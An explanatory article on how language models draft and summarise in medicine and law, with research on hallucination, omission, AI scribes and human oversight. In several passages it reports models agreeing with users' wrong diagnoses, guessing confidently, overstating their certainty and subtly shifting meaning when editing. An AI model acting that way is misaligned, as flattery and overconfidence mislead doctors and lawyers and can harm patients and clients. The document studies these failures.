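# Language models as drafting aids and as decision-makers in medicine and law, and the case for human oversight

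## How language models write and err, and what human oversight means

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text in reply to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, doctors and lawyers have used these tools for letters, notes, research and summaries, and professional bodies have had to decide what the tools may do. These bodies usually allow a model to draft, summarise and suggest, but require a person to decide what happens to the patient, client or litigant. Whether that division makes sense depends a good deal on how the models go wrong and what the person overseeing them does.

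### One word at a time

A model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It takes in everything written so far (the instruction, any documents the user has added, its own reply up to that point) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. So the probability of a reply $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to an input $c$ is

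$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term in that product measures how likely some text is to come next, not whether it is true. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The patient takes 5 mg of". If the record in the input names the drug, that name gets a high probability. If nothing in the input names it, a drug that often comes in 5 mg tablets gets a high probability instead, and the sentence reads just as well.

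Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers again, partly using human ratings of the model's replies, so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. Many current models also write out lengthy working before they answer. This helps a lot with multi-step problems, but the models generate the working token by token too.

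### Why fluent text can be false

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its source, presented as if it were sound. In a clinic, it might be a dose that nobody prescribed; in a law office, it might be a judgment that no court gave, with a plausible case name and a correctly formatted citation. A person who cites an appeal court in perfect style has usually read some of its cases. A language model can get the style right even when the content is wrong, so readers can't judge its accuracy well by how competent it sounds.

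Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Some facts, such as the date of a minor tribunal ruling, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from similar facts. If the date appears only once in the training text, or never, the model can't tell it from other plausible dates. Where true and false statements look alike in this way, errors follow from the statistics alone. Later training doesn't remove these errors, they argue, because most tests of models reward guessing.

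Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-k(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p>k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of three points, guessing is better only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy along these lines, changing the scoring of the tests that already dominate the field instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Their diagnosis seems sound as far as it goes, but developers choose their own training rewards, so public leaderboards can't be the only cause.

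Training on human ratings also favours plausible inventions over admissions of ignorance, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations of hallucination, including the finding that raters prefer replies that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings may therefore agree with a doctor who types "this looks like gout, doesn't it?" even when the diagnosis is wrong.

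The same review covers a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof doesn't give an error rate for any particular task, so it rules out little beyond perfect reliability. There is some evidence that larger models have internal signals of their own uncertainty, good enough to give reasonably accurate confidence levels on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Both findings can be true if models have these signals but training has rewarded them for writing confidently anyway.

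### Grounding

The most common defence is grounding, which means supplying the model with source text to work from. A user can attach the patient's record or the lease, or software can search a database and put the best-matching passages into the input ahead of the question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Grounding changes $c$ in the formula above. Once the right drug name is in the input, it becomes the most likely continuation, and the model no longer depends on what it retained from training. The reader can also check the answer against the source text.

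Errors survive grounding for several reasons. The search can return the wrong passage or a rule that has since been replaced. The model can mix the facts of two cases that are adjacent in the input. When the record gives an unusual dose, training still biases the model somewhat toward the usual one. A reference can lead to a real document that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Grounding also does little to prevent the model from omitting important parts of the source. Researchers have measured both errors and omissions in summaries, where the whole source is in the input.

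### Strong and uneven

Even so, language models in late 2026 are extremely strong, and the idea that they can't do arithmetic is years out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists some recent results, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest, computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and a reported formalization by Levent Alpöge of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

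The same models still make mistakes on questions that a child could answer, and Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built their exam to find out how often. They wrote simple questions, each aimed at one ability, and kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. They then added three close variants of each question, making 544 questions in 136 families of four. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of them stay private so that developers can't train on the answers.

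On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The strict measure gives credit for a family of four questions only if the model gets all four right on all four attempts. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and full credit for 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got full credit for 73.7% of families, and the weakest model for 18.6%. The top five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they have the ability to answer correctly but don't apply it every time.

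If Astra's errors fell at random, 16 right answers in a row at 97.8% each would happen about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$). The actual figure is 92.4%, so the errors must bunch together on certain questions. This makes checking a model's work somewhat easier, because a person can learn to look for bunched errors. But the weak spots change with each model, and a wrong answer looks the same on the page as a right one. Rojas points out that small error rates compound when a model works through many steps. With independent errors and 97% accuracy per step, a chain of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds.

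The exam doesn't measure how often a model errs in ordinary work, since its questions started from known failures. It also doesn't show that people are more accurate. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of things that people see easily, shows a similar weakness. The best of its eight models, allowed three tries per question, scored 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting. Typed letters are safe from this sort of error, but medicine and law also handle many scanned faxes with handwriting in the margin, which are not.

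### Four roles, with two examples

A general practitioner might see a 61-year-old man who has been tired for three months, has lost weight and has a 200-page medical record. A solicitor might represent a tenant facing eviction and have a thick file of letters, rent statements and photographs of damp to read.

A doctor can use a language model to draft a referral letter to a specialist, and a solicitor can use one to draft a letter to a landlord. In drafting, the model produces text that a professional will edit and take responsibility for. Either of them can also have the model summarise a record or file on one page, which means producing a shorter text meant to keep what matters in the source. They can also use it to explore possibilities, such as what could explain a man's tiredness and weight loss at a given age, or what defences a tenant might have. A list of possibilities doesn't commit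 anyone to a decision, and a bad suggestion wastes only a moment if someone reads it critically.

The doctor must then decide whether to refer the man urgently or wait for blood tests, and the tenant, on the solicitor's advice, must decide whether to accept the landlord's offer or go to a hearing. These are high-stakes judgements, meaning choices under uncertainty, often involving values, that can seriously harm someone and are hard to undo. If the model's output settles such a question when a person was supposed to, that is delegation. It can happen unintentionally. For example, if a one-page summary leaves out the man's weight loss, that omission largely settles the question against an urgent referral.

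### How much doctors and lawyers use these tools

In January 2026 the American Medical Association, the main professional body of US doctors, began a survey of 1,692 physicians. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% used at least one AI application in their own work, up from 48% in 2024. The report's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. Of the physicians who answered, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. Another common use was writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), followed by summarising patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. Practice therefore mostly follows the official division of labour, though a minority of physicians already use AI for work closer to the decision. British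 general practice seems to have started from a lower level. In the summer of 2025 the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in their clinical work.

Figures for lawyers' use of AI vary with the question asked. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 US attorneys, 70% of those at law firms used AI at least weekly. The share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. The Law Gazette reported a figure of 89% for the UK and Ireland from the software company Clio, though Clio sells such tools and counted use "in some capacity". In the same research, only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them about using AI.

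Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that, at the level of organisations, 41% of law firms and 47% of corporate legal departments were using generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Over half of the individual professionals in the same survey used public tools such as ChatGPT for work. Some of them probably did so in offices that had not officially adopted any such tools, where any checking is left to the individual. Among the legal professionals who used generative AI, 80% did legal research with it, 73% summarised documents and 59% drafted briefs or memos.

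### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can examine, change or stop what an AI system does. This definition covers three quite different jobs.

The first form of oversight is approval before each output takes effect, often called having a "human in the loop". The model drafts a referral letter, and the doctor reads and signs it before it is sent. Approval can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but it requires the most human work because someone must review every letter. That work is only worthwhile if the reviewer examines the specific output for the specific case and has the time, information and authority to reject it. A doctor who signs forty letters without reading them has in effect delegated the decision to the model. Even a doctor who reads them is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount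 evidence against it.

Under supervision, or a "human on the loop", the system acts by default and a person watches with the power to step in. A clinic might let software answer routine messages about opening hours and repeat prescriptions while a nurse monitors the queue. One person can cover far more this way, but the nurse has to notice an odd reply before the patient acts on it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, push work towards this form of oversight. A US attorney who spoke to Thomson Reuters was happy to prompt a model and review the result, but thought that agents' removal of oversight was "a step too far". Only 15% of professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey said that their organisation used agents, and another 53% said that theirs was planning or considering it.

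An audit takes place after the letters have gone out. Each month, a partner in the law firm checks fifty of them against the files. An audit can't undo harm a letter has already done, and small samples often miss rare errors. If one letter in a hundred contains a serious error, a random sample of fifty will include none of those letters about 60% of the time. But the partner can see patterns that a solicitor signing one letter at a time usually can't, such as a model repeatedly getting one kind of notice period wrong.

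## Drafting text that a professional edits and signs

A solicitor who asks a language model to draft a letter to a landlord usually knows what it has to say, for example that the boiler has been broken since October, the tenant has reported it twice, and the landlord must repair it. She could write the letter herself in twenty minutes. If the draft gives the wrong month or threatens a claim that the tenant doesn't want to bring, she will probably notice, because she is checking it against what she already knows. Once she signs the letter, she is responsible for any mistakes left in it.

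Drafting suits language models well because the solicitor supplies the content, which is the models' weak point. This works less well when she hasn't yet decided what the letter should say, or when she signs the draft out of habit.

### Notes from a consultation

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is among the most favourable cases in medicine for this kind of drafting, because the doctor was in the room and can check the note against her own memory while it is fresh. Most of the early studies were pilots without a control group, but in 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials.

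In a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which probably dilutes both figures. If Nabla saved no time on the other visits, and the visits were otherwise alike, it cut note time by around a third when physicians used it.

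Lukac and colleagues also surveyed the physicians. On a 10-to-50 scale covering burnout and working conditions, both scribe groups improved by almost three points more than the control group. Perceived workload, on a scale up to 400, fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though the Nabla result just missed statistical significance. DAX users therefore felt at least as much relief as Nabla users, even though DAX saved them no measurable time. Physicians in both groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies came up "occasionally", but they could only report the errors they noticed. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

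UCLA Health's press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial took place at a single medical centre over a short period. UCLA Health used Claude to help draft the release, and the trial's authors and the press staff edited it. It's hard to think of a safer use, since the editors included the people who knew the trial's findings best.

The other trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave Abridge's scribe to 66 practitioners in three randomly assigned waves. Forty-eight were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Afshar and Baumann (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. With the most extreme values removed, time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal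 hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant once they dropped the top 3% of observations.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the Wisconsin trial, reports that the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04). This rise was not statistically significant because the Wisconsin team had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between two main outcomes, so the p-value needed to be below 0.025.

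The Wisconsin team also graded 7,966 notes. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions. These averages are encouraging, but the grader was itself a language model, and accuracy scores varied more than scores for any other quality, so some notes were probably poor. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can update a scribe without notice. A doctor who has learned where its notes tend to go wrong may then have to learn again.

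Results from 2026 are similar, with modest savings. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, describes a third randomised trial, by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn and reported less burnout and shorter note times. A much larger, non-randomised study at five US academic institutions compared about 1,800 clinicians who had adopted scribes with about 6,800 who hadn't. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) puts the difference at 16 fewer minutes of documentation and about half an extra visit a week. The 16 minutes are per eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of the field.

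*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which observers sat in on 169 consultations and timed nine clinicians, rather than relying on computer logs. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but total time per patient did not change significantly.

These savings are much smaller than the 69.1% cut in documentation time reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated visits. Savings also depend on what the AI scribe is compared with. Most studies compare it with a doctor's usual way of writing notes, but some emergency departments already employ human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of one such department by Morey and colleagues, in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes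 of each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Trained human scribes apparently produce notes that are closer to finished. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* valued DAX but said "it simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing".

Burnout fell a lot even though little time was saved. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the five-institution study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the minutes saved are unlikely to account fully for the drop. The scribe may also make the work less unpleasant. In Singapore, clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77.1% of the consultation when they used the scribe, up from 69.6%. Another possible explanation is that doctors know whether software is writing their notes, and the Wisconsin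 trial only took people who were willing to use it. Enthusiasts who get the tool they wanted may well report feeling better. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty, and the range of burnout effects it predicts for a new setting includes no effect.

### Letters and memos in law

In an early experiment in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to write short workplace documents and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

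Early results in legal work were less promising. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and had the work graded blind. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and a larger team then ran another trial with two newer kinds of tool. They tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and Vincent AI, which grounds its answers in a legal database. The team recruited 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan, and each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two with neither. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Needham (2025), in *New Research from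 Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that graders marked the work on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that quality rose in four of the six tasks, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The time taken fell in five of the six, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. The published version, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in those five tasks. OpenAI and Vincent's owner gave the students free access to the tools but didn't fund the research.

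The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear improvement only when students using o1-preview had a single document to analyse. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the set. These results fit the view that a model reliably improves the prose, but getting the law right still depends on the person or the sources supplied.

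LawSites also reports 11 hallucinations in the finished work with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent, the latter about the same as for students working without AI. Each condition covered around 250 assignments, so students using o1-preview missed about one hallucination per 23 assignments, which is too many for a court filing. But these students were writing about law that was new to them, and they had no real clients. A housing solicitor who has written two hundred letters about damp is better placed to spot an invented rule. Both tools also date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so the error counts are probably a poor guide to current ones.

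### A reply to a patient

Many patients can now write to their doctor through an online portal, and record systems offer the doctor a drafted reply. This differs from the solicitor's letter because the doctor often hasn't decided anything when the message arrives.

Suppose a woman ten days into a cycle of chemotherapy writes that she has had a temperature of 38.4°C since last night and asks whether she can take paracetamol. A language model might draft a fluent reply that gives the right dose, suggests rest and water, and asks her to call if the fever lasts another day. But chemotherapy weakens the immune system, and a fever at that stage can mean an infection that kills within hours. Whoever sends this reply has implicitly decided that she should stay at home today. A doctor who reads the draft only for errors may check the dose, make the tone warmer and never ask whether she should come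 in.

Legal drafts can also contain decisions. A letter that offers a landlord "a realistic plan to repay the arrears" concedes that the tenant owes them. When a judge uses a model to draft the reasons for a ruling, the draft can include the ruling itself.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested replies of this kind in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted an answer to each. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages in their own words, then edited 26 of GPT-4's drafts until they thought them fit to send. The results cover 156 assessments, more than the number of drafts, because two doctors assessed some of the drafts.

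In 11 of those assessments (7.1%), the doctor judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, and in one more (0.6%), death. Most of the harmful drafts had correct medical facts but conveyed the wrong level of urgency. In 77% of cases, the doctors still felt that the drafts made them more efficient.

The doctors' light editing of the drafts is more troubling. Replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. In content, the edited replies were statistically indistinguishable from the drafts and very different from the unaided replies. The drafts contained more education and advice on self-care than the doctors' own replies, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise. Agreement between doctors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.10 for their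 own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own, and ask how far this is still "decision support".

The similarity may be partly harmless. A busy doctor may leave in three harmless paragraphs about hydration because deleting them takes effort, and that alone would make edited replies resemble the drafts and each other. More agreement may even be an improvement, since a patient's advice shouldn't depend much on who opens the message. The study involved no real patients and didn't measure outcomes. But leftover paragraphs don't explain why instructions were missing. If a draft didn't tell the patient to be seen, a doctor who wanted that had to add it, and the overall resemblance suggests that this often didn't happen. Doctors sometimes send faulty drafts unchanged, but here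 they were editing, and the drafts' assessments of the cases still seem largely to have survived.

Better models reduce the harm from any single draft. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from hospital-managed systems running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought they would need much less editing. These are no longer leading models, so current drafts may be better still. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish clinical safety. Less editing is desirable, but it also means that the doctor corrects fewer of the model's assumptions about urgency.

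*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI-generated messages. Edits about clinical interpretation took the longest per message, but edits about scheduling took more time in total because they were so common. Interpretive edits probably take longer because the doctor has to think about the patient, whereas correcting an appointment time is clerical. Sucharitrak reports that an earlier study of drafted replies, which had no control group, found no time savings but lower workload and exhaustion. The lack of time savings is roughly what one would expect if the doctor still does the thinking.

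Having the doctor decide what to do before the model drafts a reply should help. She reads the message, decides that the woman must come in this morning, and tells the model to write that. She can then check the draft against her decision, like the solicitor with the broken boiler. This saves less time than opening a finished reply, because she has to look at the case first. She can reasonably start from the draft when there is little to decide, as with a message about parking or a repeat appointment.

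### Whether writing is part of thinking

People often don't know what they think until they write, so they can't always decide first. A doctor writing a referral letter for the tired 61-year-old may reach the sentence about his weight, notice that it doesn't fit her explanation of poor sleep, and change her mind about how urgent his case is. Solicitors sometimes discover a flaw in an argument when they struggle to write the paragraph. Writing a first draft also involves deciding what to mention, in what order, and what to leave out. On this view, someone who hands over the first draft hands over some of the reasoning too, and editing doesn't fully restore it, because a smooth paragraph doesn't show where the professional would have struggled to write it.

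Professionals have signed other people's drafts for generations, which is the usual defence of signing a model's. Partners sign letters that trainees wrote, and consultants sign notes by junior doctors. These practices show that a person can take real responsibility for words that someone else chose. But a trainee has met the client, can say why she left something out, and will often flag the paragraph she wasn't sure about. Her clumsy sentences also help the partner find mistakes, because they tend to appear where she didn't understand the law, whereas a model's prose gives no such clue. And the partner can edit well partly because he spent ten years writing first drafts himself.

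Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota tested part of the objection in a 2026 trial. They gave about 100 law students five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out the rule. Half the students, chosen at random, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then answered comprehension questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, without AI. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* that the team expected the AI group to do worse at this stage because they hadn't worked through the material themselves.

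The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better than the control group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the group also wrote stronger second memos after losing access to the model. Schwarcz attributes the stronger second memos to a clearer grasp of the rule, which the group gained from using AI on the first. In support, he notes that the advantage on the second memo disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of the first.

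There is another possible explanation. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, students had their first memo in front of them while they wrote the second. A better first memo would help a student write the second even without better understanding, and this would produce the same statistical pattern. The comprehension questions test understanding more directly, because students answered them without the memo or the sources. AI use did no harm on those questions, which still counts against the simple form of the objection. But the researchers had told the AI group to read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions, so the result doesn't apply to someone who pastes in five documents and signs the output without taking those steps.

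In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weaker memos tended to improve, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students deferred to the model while it blurred distinctions they had drawn carefully. He has seen it "subtly shift your words" in his own writing, and writers easily miss this because they read their intended meaning into the sentence. In a legal memo, the advice can depend entirely on whether it says "must" or "may". So professionals who do their own thinking first still have to check that the model's edits haven't changed their meaning.

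None of this evidence covers more than an afternoon's work, and Schwarcz considers the long-term effects the bigger risk. He is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early, because they still have to develop the skills they will later need to judge its output. If trainees stop writing first drafts, firms will need another way to teach future partners to tell a good draft from a bad one.

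## Summarising documents, and what summaries leave out

A solicitor who checks a drafted letter already knows what it should contain, but people who ask for a summary usually don't know what is in the source. A doctor with a 200-page record may have ten minutes to prepare before the patient comes in. If a language model gives her a one-page summary, she will probably read only that.

### How a summary can fail

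A faithful summary adds nothing the source doesn't support, keeps what matters for the reader's purpose, and gives each point roughly the weight and certainty it had in the source. A summary can therefore fail by inventing content (hallucination), leaving out something that matters, or changing the emphasis, so that a statement with some basis in the source sounds more certain, more general or less urgent than it did there. For example, a radiologist's "suspicious nodule" might become "a small nodule".

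A doctor can check a summary for invented content one sentence at a time. If it lists a penicillin allergy, she can search the record for it. Changed emphasis takes closer reading, but she still has a sentence to start from. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so she has to read the whole source and ask whether each item belonged in the summary, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save. Leaving things out also makes a summary shorter and easier to read, so a bad omission can make it look better.

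### Counting errors in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted hallucinations and omissions in notes of GP consultations. They all worked for Tortus, which makes note-writing software. In each of 18 rounds, they took 25 transcripts, mostly of mock consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes in nearly every round, with the instructions or workflow changed each time, and clinicians wrote them in one round for comparison. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

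Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The team sorted hallucinations into four types:

- fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript (43%)
- negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact (30%)
- contextual errors, which mixed up unrelated topics (17%)
- causal errors, which gave a condition a cause that nobody had stated (10%)

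They counted omissions against the transcripts instead. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained something relevant that the note lacked, and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. Just over half of the major omissions were about the problem that brought the patient in. Most of the rest were about background, such as past illnesses, medication and family history.

In the 450 notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of a single error, but omissions were much more common.

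The rates changed a lot with the prompt, the written instructions to the model. An early prompt included the line "Every decision you take is life or death". The team dropped it and asked for specific details, such as every important negative finding ("no fever") and whether the patient had any drug allergies. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In a separate series of notes, laid out for electronic record systems, similar changes cut major omissions from 61 to none. But when the team had the model break the transcript into a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The best results would probably be slightly worse on new consultations, because the team improved its prompts on the same consultations it used to test them.

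A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has that chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{40}\approx 0.45$$

Hallucinations are probably not independent of each other, because one misunderstanding can produce several false sentences. For example, a model that attributes a wife's diabetes to her husband may add it to his history, his list of problems and his plan. If hallucinations always came in groups of three, only about 18% of such notes would contain any, though the average number per note would stay the same. Hallucinations also clustered by prompt, with 54 of the 191 occurring in just 25 notes, all from the round that began with a list of facts. So 45% is probably too high for a well-designed tool, and when a note contains one invented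 sentence, it is worth checking for more.

Doctors using a scribe in real clinics found errors in fewer notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) that 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried one in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of its notes. The doctors found a hallucination in 11.5% of the notes and an omission in 18%. About 5% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these notes left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, much like the tired man's. The doctors were working from memory, usually within hours of the visit, so they would have missed any omission of something they had also forgotten.

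### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient goes home from hospital, the GP relies on a discharge summary to know what happened and what to do next. A discharge summary is harder to write than a note on a single consultation, because the hospital doctor has to combine several days of notes by different people. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on this task in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had the model write the narrative part of each summary from the notes. Hospital doctors then checked the model's version and the physician's version against those notes, without knowing which was which.

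| Average number per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also have been true, since a doctor can know things that nobody wrote in the notes. The model's main weakness was leaving things out, and its summaries had twice as many omissions as the physicians' summaries.

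Omissions were also the most harmful type of error here. On a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), the model's omissions averaged 1.65 and its hallucinations 1.00. Reviewers judged that six of the model's errors, five of them omissions, could cause permanent harm or worse. The physicians made five errors that serious, all omissions. Asgari and colleagues found the reverse for single errors. Omissions may have been more harmful here because a GP who wasn't at the hospital has no other easy way to learn what the summary lacks.

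Even so, reviewers rated the two sets of summaries about equally for overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model's, 3.77 for the physicians'). The hospital doctors, who had checked every summary against the notes, rated the physicians' higher. Doctors from nursing facilities, who hadn't, leaned slightly towards the model's. This is weak evidence that omissions are hard to see without the notes, because the two groups also want different things from a summary.

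A Dutch hospital got similar results in April 2025 with a tool built into its record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs of summaries. Blinded clinicians rated the model's summaries as equally correct and more concise but less complete than the physicians'. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

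### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers ("patients in the trial" becomes "patients"), moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option", which omits the limits on time and dose and adds a claim about safety.

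LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original texts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. In a comparison on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in summaries by three of the models as in summaries by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch* (odds ratio 4.85).

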